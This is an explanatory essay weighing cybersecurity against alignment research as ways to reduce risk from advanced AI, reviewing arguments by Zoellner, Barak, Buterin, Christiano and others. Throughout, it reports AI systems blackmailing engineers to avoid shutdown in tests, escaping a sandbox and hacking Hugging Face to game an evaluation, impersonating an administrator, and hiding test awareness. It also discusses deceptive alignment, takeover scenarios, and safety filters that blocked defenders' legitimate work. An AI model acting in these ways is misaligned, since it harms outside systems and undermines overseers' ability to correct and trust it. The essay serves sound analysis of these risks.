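# Cybersecurity or alignment research: which would reduce the risks from advanced AI more, and why security spending often disappoints

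## What is being compared: cybersecurity, alignment research and the risks from AI

Cybersecurity and alignment research are two ways to reduce the harm that advanced AI could do. Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data from intruders. Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they do not.

A funder with 100 million dollars to spend on reducing the harm from advanced AI could pay engineers to repair the software that hospitals, banks and power grids run on. The funder could also pay researchers to find out why an AI model trained to be helpful sometimes deceives the people who use it. Advocates of security spending argue that a dangerous AI, or a dangerous person with an AI, would do much of the damage by breaking into other people's computers. Advocates of alignment research reply that break-ins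 are one of many possible routes to disaster. To compare the two options, the funder has to decide what counts as security, which harms matter, and what would make one option better than the other.

### Alignment research

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that whose intentions these are depends on the context. The debate over funding mostly concerns developers' intentions, so misalignment here means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. This definition is narrow. If a criminal gang trains a model to write ransomware and the model does so, it is not misaligned.

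Some alignment researchers try to change how models behave. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes took drastic steps in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this. Across three such scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

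The most efficient training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, and it matched the best training data that resembled the test with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. This is arguably more important, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test could suppress bad behaviour there and leave it in place elsewhere. A low score on a test of alignment failures may mean that the model has improved generally, or only that it behaves better in situations like those in the test.

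Other researchers try to detect what behaviour does not reveal. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that passage alone. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the passage carries information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training does not reward explanations for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

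Tools of this kind matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may therefore catch less than they used to.

### Cybersecurity and the life of one flaw

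Much security work concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. Suppose a hospital's scanning software opens image files with a small free library, and the library, through a common mistake, reserves too little memory for one kind of image. An attacker could make an image that overwrites the neighbouring memory and runs their own program on the hospital's machine. That image is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage.

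Somebody has to discover the flaw, which is called a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it do not know about it. A criminal or an intelligence service that finds a zero-day has good reason to keep it secret. A well-meaning researcher will normally report it privately to the library's maintainers and publish the details once they have had time to respond. The maintainers write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and release a new version.

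A patch protects only those who install it, so nothing has changed yet for the hospital. Its release can also help attackers, who compare the new version with the old to see what the maintainers fixed. The company that sells the scanning software must build the new library into its product and test the result. The hospital must then find a time to take its scanners out of use and update them.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, lists some of what goes wrong at this stage. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, regulation can make it difficult to change the software in a medical device, and the security staff may have forgotten that the machine exists. Newman cites the US cyber agency CISA, which often needs subpoenas to learn who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system and reports that owners do not fix most of the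 problems it detects within the same year.

Part of the trouble is an externality, meaning harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in making it. When a company fails to protect its records, its customers face the identity theft. Another part is the size of a system's attack surface, which is all the points where someone could attack it. A hospital's attack surface includes every scanner, laptop, password and supplier's login, so fixing one image library removes only one of many points.

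### Three things called security

Two people can agree that the funder should spend the money on "security" and have entirely different purchases in mind.

General hardening makes the world's computers harder for anyone to break into. It includes faster patching, safer programming languages, and login methods that leave no password for a fake website to steal. It also includes formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that software has a stated property under stated assumptions. Such a proof does not help if its assumptions are false, if the engineers specified the wrong property, or if somebody tricks an employee who has legitimate access. The argument for putting cybersecurity first is mainly an argument for general hardening. Most of the evidence on government security programmes also concerns it, as do the disputes over why security spending disappoints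 and which measures have worked.

AI-company security protects a small number of firms and, above all, their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, while securing the hardware supply chain would probably take years. Some people want to protect AI companies so that alignment researchers have time to finish their work before a rival or a criminal gets hold of a dangerous model. Other security work, such as patching hospital scanners, would do very little to give them that time.

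AI-assisted repair means using AI to find and fix flaws. It serves both of the other purposes, but the ability to find flaws is equally useful to attackers. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and although nobody had planted a way in. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Defenders are using AI too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month of autumn 2026. The dispute over whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is largely about how AI's abilities to attack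 and to defend compare, and how many of those patches reach the machines that need them.

Estimating what an extra dollar buys requires treating general hardening, security at AI companies and AI-assisted repair separately, because they have different buyers and face different obstacles.

### The risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Splitting malfunctions into ordinary accidents and misalignment helps the funder, because the two need different remedies.

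Misuse is people using AI deliberately to cause harm. It includes hacking, fraud, blackmail, political manipulation and help with biological or chemical weapons. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, all of them through familiar kinds of weakness. But fraud can work without a software exploit, for example when a swindler imitates a relative's voice on the telephone.

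Accidents are harms caused by a system's unreliability, such as when an assistant invents the dose of a drug or a coding agent deletes the wrong files. Nobody meant any harm, and the system was not pursuing some other aim. The usual remedies are better engineering and testing, which partly overlap with alignment research.

Misalignment is more worrying because a capable system may pursue the wrong aim competently. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct. Most known cases of misalignment fall well short of that, but some have already affected other people's computers. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the break-in as reconnaissance for cheating on an evaluation. Reward hacking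 means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The incident is relevant to both cybersecurity and alignment research, because stronger defences at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, and agents with better aims would not have tried to get in.

A case from AISI's own testing is harder for security advocates to use as evidence for their side. AISI saw signs of autonomy and deception that it had not prompted for in a cyber test that reached the real software platform GitHub. The testers had intentionally given the model internet access, so it had not broken out of anything.

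People could lose influence slowly, without any dramatic event. Companies, courts and ministries might each hand over decisions to AI because it is cheaper or quicker, until people can no longer steer the result. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive loss of control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that on this definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They draw on Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe how the incentives within an economy, a culture and a state could cause each to drift away from what humans prefer. This could happen without an intruder and with every system doing what its developer meant it to do, so cybersecurity and alignment research in the narrow sense would do rather little to prevent it.

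### Three meanings of "better"

Someone who calls alignment research or cybersecurity the better cause may mean that it has greater total importance, which is how much of the harm from AI would disappear if the whole problem were solved. How much AI risk involves insecure computers is a question about total importance. The answer matters a great deal for a society's long-term priorities, but it does not tell a funder how to spend 100 million dollars, because a complete solution is not available to buy.

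Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, rather than by the average dollar already spent. More money can do little for a vast problem if other people already fund the best projects or if lack of money isn't what limits progress. It can do a lot of good when spent on a neglected problem, at least until it has funded the good projects, which in a small field could happen well before new spending reaches $100 million.

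Marginal value also changes as AI takes over parts of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, researchers could already measure all ten failures with public benchmarks. The experiment gives much less reason to expect easy progress on problems that nobody can measure reliably, such as supervising a system on tasks that people cannot judge well. Security has a similar split between finding flaws, which AI is making easier, and persuading a hospital to install the patch.

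Another standard is how certain the work is to do some good. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare three traditional ways of dealing with bad actors, which are prevention (locks on doors), deterrence (prisons) and alignment (bringing up children to share our values). They observe that research on loss of control has concentrated on alignment because powerful systems were expected to make the other two impossible. They doubt this, and they see a huge advantage in prevention because it also protects against today's malicious humans. A funder who hardens a hospital's network has done some good even if no AI ever turns against anyone. The weakness of this standard is that the work may not reduce the harm the funder set out to reduce. A fall in ransomware attacks, for example, is poor evidence of how the same network would fare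 against a far more capable intruder.

The standards can rank the same two problems very differently, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose problem A accounts for 60 units of expected harm and problem B for 20, where neither stands for cybersecurity or alignment research. By total importance, A ranks well ahead. But if another 100 million dollars would remove a thousandth of A, or 0.06 units, and a fiftieth of B, or 0.4 units, then B is almost seven times better on marginal value. Now suppose someone proposes a long shot on A with a one in twenty chance of removing 10 units. Its expected value is 0.5 units, so A is ahead again, though the funder has a nineteen in twenty chance of achieving nothing.

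## The case for putting cybersecurity first

The case for cybersecurity rests mainly on what an attacker needs, whatever its goals. An AI system that set out to seize power would have to acquire money, computing power and control over other people's machines. So would a criminal with ambitious plans and a capable model. Breaking into computers is an obvious way to get all of these. If defenders make that hard enough, the attack fails, even if nobody has understood or corrected the AI's goals.

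The case for funding security ahead of alignment research depends on three claims. A hostile AI must depend on insecure computers, defenders must be able to secure those computers against an attacker far more capable than today's criminals, and the next dollar must do more good in security than in alignment research. The second claim probably holds only if defenders have AI nearly as good as the attacker's. Few people who favour security defend all three claims, and some need only one or two because their conclusion is more modest.

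### Takeover as a kind of crime

Logan Zoellner linked AI takeover to crime most directly, in the forum post *An effective AI safety initiative* (2024). Zoellner was annoyed that a Californian bill on the most powerful AI models seemed to address only theoretical harms. In almost every realistic takeover scenario, Zoellner argued, the AI gets access to the internet, makes a great deal of money, and uses it to gather resources until nobody can stop it. Criminals already accumulate power this way, so Zoellner concluded that "stopping hacking is stopping AI from taking over the world". Zoellner allowed one exception, a superintelligence that skips these steps and kills people with microscopic machines of its own design.

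Zoellner expected the first malevolent system to resemble ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose creator had told it to survive and cause as much chaos as possible. It would be barely more intelligent than GPT-4, but able to run common internet scams and use the proceeds to rent more processors. A society that responds well to such early attacks would be better prepared for later ones.

One commenter could not think of a single takeover story with this plot, and offered a counterexample by the writer Gwern. In Gwern's story, the AI considers earning money legitimately, decides that would take too long, and instead finds a zero-day that gives it about a billion usable machines. Zoellner agreed and changed "money" to "resources". The change barely weakens the argument, since an AI that hacks because earning is too slow depends even more on insecure computers. The story's speed is a bigger problem, because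 the proposal that follows would be of little use if a takeover happened that fast. Zoellner thought that pace unlikely.

### Shutting attackers down sooner

Zoellner borrows a model from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer. For an attacker who reinvests the proceeds, the equivalent number is the resources gained in an attack divided by the resources used to carry it out.

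Suppose an agent spends 100 dollars on computing to run a scam and collects 150 dollars before somebody shuts the scam down. If it puts everything into the next scam and keeps collecting 1.5 times what it spends, it has almost 5,800 dollars after ten rounds. Now suppose defenders don't prevent any scams but shut each one down in half the time, so that the agent collects only 75 dollars for every 100 it spends. After ten rounds, it has less than six dollars left.

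This arithmetic assumes that gains are proportional to time. If the agent gains g dollars a day, runs for T days and spends c dollars, the ratio is gT/c, and the agent grows whenever T is longer than c/g. For a scam that costs 100 dollars and brings in 150 over ten days, the break-even point is six days and sixteen hours. But theft is often less steady. An agent that empties the richest account first might have 120 of its 150 dollars by the halfway point, so halving its time would still leave a ratio of 1.2. Cheaper computing also helps the attacker. If the shortened scam gains 75 dollars but costs 50 instead of 100, the ratio is 1.5 again, so defenders would have to keep getting faster to stop the ratio from rising as computing costs fall.

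Zoellner proposed an emergency line for hacking, a "911" that people could reach by telephone, website or social media. Its staff would quickly check each report and pass it to the relevant authorities. Zoellner thought that many readers could build a first version of the website in an afternoon. Even if the service only stopped a thousand grandmothers from each losing $10,000 to a caller posing as a grandson in jail, it would save $10 million.

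The hotline can speed up only what happens after a victim notices. If the ten-day scam goes undetected for eight days, a service that eliminates the remaining two still leaves the agent with 120 dollars and a ratio of 1.2. An AI trying to grow would presumably target companies rather than individuals, because a company might take months to notice an intruder using its spare processors, while a person who has wired money to a stranger may realise the mistake the same evening.

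A commenter on the post also objected that a public reporting site would do nothing for the groups that most need to secure their systems, and added that people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Zoellner was addressing, already worked on cybersecurity in connection with AI risk. Another commenter rejected shifting the focus from future harms to present ones, arguing that the bill was meant to prevent AI systems from killing everyone and that answering it with a plan against fraud was like answering a climate bill with a proposal to spend more on education.

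The objection about who gets protected is strongest against the hotline, because an AI's path from petty theft to serious power would run through cloud providers, banks and data centres, which do not learn about intrusions from a public telephone number. The objection does not weaken the growth ratio, which applies just as well to a cloud provider that gets faster at detecting stolen accounts. The climate analogy is fair if takeover has little to do with ordinary hacking, but it does not address Zoellner's premise that the two are closely connected.

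### People with AI against an AI

An agent only slightly smarter than GPT-4 is a modest opponent, but in 2022 Barak and Edelman considered a much stronger one, an AI with superhuman abilities and long-term goals of its own. They doubted that it would overwhelm people, because people would have the help of AI systems for writing code, designing proteins and finding flaws. Barak and Edelman call these systems "short-term" because somebody can judge each piece of their work on its own merits.

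Loss of control therefore requires more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. In several key domains, AIs with such goals would have to be the only powerful ones, so that a country or company that used only short-term systems would be at a severe disadvantage. Barak and Edelman doubt that this would happen, partly because the world is chaotic. Better models greatly improve tomorrow's weather forecast but barely improve next month's, and they expect the same of plans for companies and countries. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and medical doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned roughly three times as much. If long-range leadership mainly required the ability to process information, the executives should have scored higher.

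Another of their reasons comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. The system learns little from a reward that comes only after many steps, because most attempts fail before reaching it. If each step has a 1 percent chance of failure, 37 percent of attempts reach a reward that is 100 steps away, but only about one in 23,000 reach a reward that is 1,000 steps away.

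The Swedish scores are weak evidence about machines because the men tested differed from one another far less than a superhuman AI might differ from all of them. A reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that works. The argument from training has held up less well. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2025) noted in *My response to AI 2027* that, by mid-2025, the length of the tasks AI systems could complete on their own had been doubling roughly every seven months.

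In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face. The blogger xlr8harder recounts in *Secure Everything* how the system escaped from its isolated test environment through a zero-day, moved across OpenAI's research network until it found internet access, and then used stolen credentials and further zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Its aim was a good benchmark score, which is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition. They did warn that systems with short-term goals could be risky, but they also hoped to use such systems to monitor other AIs and harden computers against attacks by those AIs. The incident makes that plan look riskier. It also strengthens their argument for security, since an agent can evidently do serious damage to other people's computers without any long-term goals.

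### The argument that defence wins in the end

Barak and Edelman only suggest that people with short-term AI might greatly expand the range of formally verified systems. Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued the point at more length in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin accepts the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029 in the scenario.

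He begins with the pandemic, suggesting that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, prompt testing threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. The numbers are guesses, but defenders would not need complete success. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

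All of this would be worthless if the AI could disable the sensors and filters by hacking them. Buterin therefore says his case holds only if the AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack all the other defences at once, and does not control public debate so thoroughly that people stop wanting to defend themselves. Cybersecurity is one of several defences in his argument, and most of the others depend on it to work.

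Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about software security than most specialists. He expects attackers to find a great many bugs while only they have a superhuman bug finder. Once everybody has one, he argues, developers will run it on their code before release, and attackers who run it afterwards will find nothing new. He expects flaws to persist where human intentions are too complicated to write down precisely, and in software that nobody has much reason to secure, but he does not think either exception covers the code that keeps people alive.

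His evidence for the trend is thin. It is a line showing bugs per thousand lines of code over time, from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and it assumes top-quality security techniques, which most organisations do not use. His stronger argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot produce code without such flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to Kokotajlo and Alexander, but it helps a funder much less, because it does not show that the hospital's scanner will be running that code when the attack comes.

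Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected to going through the AI's weapons one at a time. In a discussion of the essay, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than the ones being examined. Taken to its limit, this objection would rule out every possible defence, but Demski needs only the weaker claim that defenders have to anticipate the attack while the attacker can choose it. Buterin's best answer is again deterrence, which requires the AI to be unsure of success but does not require defenders to have thought of everything.

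In a post, xlr8harder also hopes that we can run out of bugs, calling the number of exploitable bugs in deployed software "enormous but finite". xlr8harder wants government and industry to organise the largest security audit in history, even if ordinary users get less access to AI while it runs. But a finite number of bugs does not help much if programmers keep adding more. Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 serious flaws, audits remove 30 percent of the total each year, and new code adds 200. The total would settle at about 667, where removals equal additions. For it to settle at 100 with the same audits, developers could add only 30 flaws a year. Buterin's version is better in this respect because it gives developers the bug finder before release.

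Another difficulty, raised by a reader of xlr8harder's post, is that checking for every known vulnerability does not stop somebody from discovering a new one. Formal verification is the usual answer, because a proof covers every possible attack on the property it states, including those nobody has thought of. Buterin has since put more weight on it, arguing in May 2026 that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity (Inabinet 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*).

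### Defenders need good AI, and time

Buterin accepts that his argument fails if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up, because he considers defence unrealistic in that case. Many alignment researchers hope that a well-meaning company with an aligned AI will take the lead and keep everyone safe. Buterin sees a high risk that this would make the world less safe, because nobody would have countermeasures left if the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned. So he worries more than many people in AI safety about restrictions on open-weight models, though he does not think that releasing a model openly is enough to justify speeding up AI progress.

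According to xlr8harder, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack in 2026 with commercial American models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. A log of 17,000 events, full of real exploits and stolen passwords, looks much the same whether the user is attacking or defending. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own hardware. xlr8harder concludes that limits on models' hacking abilities restrict only defenders, because attackers specialise in getting round controls. The case is convincing evidence that filters can hinder defenders, but weak evidence that they don't slow attackers, because the attacker was an OpenAI model whose refusals OpenAI had switched off for a test.

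OpenAI wants defenders to have wider access to AI models. Its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes a limited period in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. After that, the company expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread. It asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide models, funding and practical help. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, because it sells the models it wants defenders to use. Still, it proposes sensible measures of success, such as how many organisations are protected and whether fixes actually work. The letter does not compare security with alignment research, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that any additional money should go to alignment research.

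Buterin himself found the shortage of time the most compelling objection. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he said roughly that people could build all these defences with half a century to prepare, but superintelligence may be only six years away, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down (Buterin, 2025). He responded with two proposals. The first would make the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking it, liable for the catastrophe that follows. This targets the externality in security spending. If liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Since he thinks this may be necessary, he does not believe that better security will be ready in time on its own.

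### Doing good whether or not an AI turns hostile

Other arguments for security do not depend on defeating a superintelligence. In the comments on his essay with Edelman, Barak conceded that deterring an AI would be very problematic but thought that prevention might be feasible. He found research on prevention more attractive than alignment, partly because it could also be used against malicious people, whom he considered the more likely danger, and partly because it did not require speculating about long-term planning AIs, which did not yet exist.

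The point about malicious people has held up well. A model that obeys a criminal gang protects nobody from the gang, whereas a patched server keeps out both the gang and the model. The point about speculation is weaker now than it was in 2022, because alignment researchers have since measured blackmail and sabotage in models that people already use, although only in test scenarios. Defenders who want to stop a future superintelligence also have to speculate about what it could do. Barak still told his critics that he was very supportive of alignment research.

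Buterin has a more political reason for preferring defence. "D/acc" stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Alignment research is meant to make the AIs good, but somebody still has to decide whose intentions they follow, whereas a secure power station benefits the people nearby regardless of whose intentions those are.

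The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from a much less dramatic forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations were slow to adapt. They regard catastrophic misalignment as too speculative to guide policy, and they expect companies to trust a system with important jobs only after it has performed well in minor ones. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it under many possible futures.

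They use phishing to explain why they would place defences outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketing department or a thief. Email filters, browsers that warn about fake websites, and operating systems that block unauthorised access can all work regardless of who wrote the message or whether a machine helped. They also worked against human swindlers before language models existed. This argument is convincing for misuse, but less so for a misaligned agent that already has legitimate access to a company's systems, because defences against unauthorised access would not stop it.

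The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give defenders more time, but it would also slow the defenders themselves, such as a hospital that has to replace its old scanners. Attackers can adopt a new tool without anyone's permission. The Hugging Face incident also raises doubts about the idea that systems will prove themselves in minor jobs first, because it happened during a test, which is about as minor a job as an AI can have.

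### What each author has to assume

These authors agree on a good deal of policy while relying on quite different premises.

| Author | What has to be true | What the author can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Zoellner | A hostile AI grows by theft and hacking, slowly enough for people to react | Defences that would hold against a superintelligence |
| Barak and Edelman | People with short-term AI can match an AI with long-term goals, or malicious people are the larger danger | The claim that every takeover involves hacking |
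| Buterin | Critical software can become nearly free of exploitable flaws, and no single actor gets far ahead | The claim that cybersecurity is enough by itself |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly, and defences outside the model work against misuse | Any view about how a takeover would happen |
| xlr8harder | Audits remove flaws faster than programmers add them, and defenders get the best models | Any view about misalignment |

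Zoellner makes the most direct argument for treating security as AI safety, but it rests on the most vulnerable premise, since it fails if an AI could take over without hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor are hardest to refute on that point, mainly because they set takeover aside, so someone who thinks misalignment is the main danger has little reason to accept their priorities. Buterin takes misalignment seriously and gives the fullest account of how defence could work, but he also says that alignment work is "still good" and supports slowing AI down.

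None of them shows that the next dollar would reduce AI risk more if spent on security than on alignment research. Zoellner comes closest, by arguing that the hotline would be so cheap that preventing some ordinary fraud would justify its cost, but that could be true even if the hotline reduced AI risk less than alignment research would. Barak's argument is about how widely useful and how certain the benefits of prevention are. He did not compare budgets, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed him on this in reply.

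## The case for putting alignment research first

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center, answered Barak and Edelman in the comments on their 2022 essay. He agreed with much of it. He thought AI systems would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, and that developers who deliberately kept to such tasks could delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. He also thought AI would probably never take over, but he put the chance at roughly 10 to 20 percent and considered that the largest single part of the risk to humanity's survival.

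Christiano conceded that cybersecurity was an unusual field in which defenders could plausibly win even against a much more capable attacker, although they were not winning yet. He worried about everything else an AI could attack. Engineers cannot patch the weaknesses of voters or generals as they can those of software. He therefore expected work on prevention to reduce the risk from future AI only modestly. He found it scary to rely on such work for defence, but thought it could at least delay trouble.

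He accepted Barak's view that malicious people were the more likely danger, but he expected misalignment to do more harm in total and thought work on it received far too little money compared with cybersecurity.

### Defenders who rely on AI

Christiano doubted prevention mainly because people would need AI to do it. If AI systems are superhuman even at short tasks, people cannot detect and contain their misbehaviour without help from other AI systems. If alignment problems are widespread, the systems acting as guards may join the attack. When Edelman asked whether this assumed that the guards had long-term goals, Christiano said it did. If the most effective systems all have such goals and can achieve them by acting together, the conflict to worry about is between those systems and everyone else.

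The best argument for alignment research is probably that, if it succeeds, AI systems won't be hostile in the first place, whereas security only limits what a hostile system can reach. This matters most when somebody has deliberately given the system access. Suppose a hospital that cannot afford security staff buys an AI agent to install patches and watch the network at night. The agent needs administrator rights on most of the machines. Locked-down accounts and verified code may stop an outsider, but they offer much less protection against the agent that maintains them. The hospital could divide the rights among several agents or have a person approve large changes, but it would lose some of the speed and savings that made the agent attractive.

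Barak himself recommends this use of AI. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he expects AI agents to give even small businesses and non-profits a round-the-clock security staff. Cybersecurity depends more on alignment as AI agents do more of the work.

However, alignment research helps only with systems whose developers apply it. Criminals have no reason to apply it, and one careless company could release a dangerous system even if all its competitors had solved alignment. Alignment can replace security only if every developer of powerful AI adopts it, or if the aligned systems are strong enough to contain the unaligned ones.

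### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

Barak and Edelman expected systems trained on short tasks to keep short-term goals. Christiano described two ways in which this could go wrong.

In his first example, a company has an AI write software. People could judge the code by reading it along with the AI's explanations. Or the company could run the code, watch the servers, see what users say in the first hour, and reward the AI for good results. Running the code is usually a much better test, especially once the AI programs better than its reviewers, so companies would be under pressure to reward results. But this also rewards anything that makes the results look good, such as code that deletes error logs or fakes user reports. The system's goal is still short-term at this stage, because it only needs a good score within the hour.

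The long-term goal comes from the attempt to fix this. Weeks later the company discovers the tampering, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back, and trains the AI on those incidents as examples of what not to do. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn not to tamper in ways the company would later discover, since both avoid the penalty equally well. An AI that has learned the second lesson has to consider what people will find out over weeks or months, although the company only wanted it to write code. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern.

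Developers could get the same result by discarding the systems they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts with 100 systems. Five are honest, five have long-term goals and tamper only if nobody will ever find out, and 90 are opportunists that tamper whenever it benefits them that day. Each review catches 40 percent of the remaining opportunists, and the developer removes them. After ten reviews, less than one opportunist remains on average, and almost half of the surviving systems have long-term goals, up from 5 percent. The reviews have removed the opportunists without distinguishing the systems with long-term goals from the honest ones.

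Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 percent chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the warning signs, since even a superhuman system would struggle to hide everything and a misaligned AI would hurt a business much as a dishonest employee would. Another commenter replied that a standard training method might make visible incidents rarer, leaving little reason to investigate further. Edelman agreed that the argument would be convincing if the harm fell almost entirely on outsiders, but was unsure that it would. If it does, alignment suffers from the same externality as cybersecurity.

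The second mechanism, deceptive alignment, can arise even if no one rewards tampering. Training changes a model to improve its score. Suppose a model picks up a long-term goal during training and becomes capable enough to understand how training works. A low score would lead to changes that might alter its goal, so the best way to preserve the goal is to score well for now. This is true of almost any long-term goal, so many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. Behavioural tests would not expose the problem, because the model would do whatever scores well as long as it believed it was in training. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 25 percent chance that deceptive alignment would become serious soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

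Edelman found this speculative but plausible, and doubted that anyone could reason about it reliably. Several kinds of model might achieve the same score, and the kind that training produces depends on tendencies that researchers call inductive biases. Edelman thought that without close analogies in existing systems or a good theoretical model, predictions about these biases were probably far off.

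Edelman also gave specific reasons for optimism. A model that aims at the task itself can build up its skill over many training episodes, so it should do better than a model with an unrelated long-term goal, which must work out in each episode how to score well. If the goal were in a separate part of the system, developers might be able to discourage long-term goals directly. Deception would also have to arise extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument. Christiano replied that inconsistent deception was more likely and would be much less dangerous, but that developers might still be unable to tell which of their models were deceptive.

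Edelman's caution about predictions applies to both sides. If nobody can predict what goals training will produce, nobody can be confident that they will be short-term. This uncertainty is a good reason to do alignment research on how goals form during training. Barak also considered it an interesting technical question whether short-term training can produce long-term goals.

### Which side has to speculate more

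Barak preferred prevention partly because alignment research seemed to require speculation about long-term planning AIs that did not yet exist. Christiano answered that the two fields were in a similar position. Most alignment research, measured in money or hours, dealt with existing models, for example by making them more robust or finding ways to supervise them at tasks where they outperformed people. Security engineers also worked on present-day problems. People in both fields hoped this work would help with future AI, but that was speculative.

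Christiano also defended the more theoretical work. Cryptographers study what would be secure against computers that may never exist, and sometimes learn things that apply to real ones. Alignment researchers could likewise study situations in which ordinary training would lead to catastrophe, even if those situations never occur.

Security and alignment research both involve speculation, but with security more of it is about whether success would prevent a takeover, and with alignment research more of it is about whether the work will succeed. Patching a flaw removes it for every attacker, including a superintelligent one, but that attacker might not need the flaw, or need to hack anything at all. Aligning a superhuman system would clearly matter, but a method that works on today's models may not work on that system.

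Barak's complaint is much less convincing now that alignment researchers have real misaligned systems to study, including those in the blackmail tests and the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which agents from OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks and impersonated its administrator.

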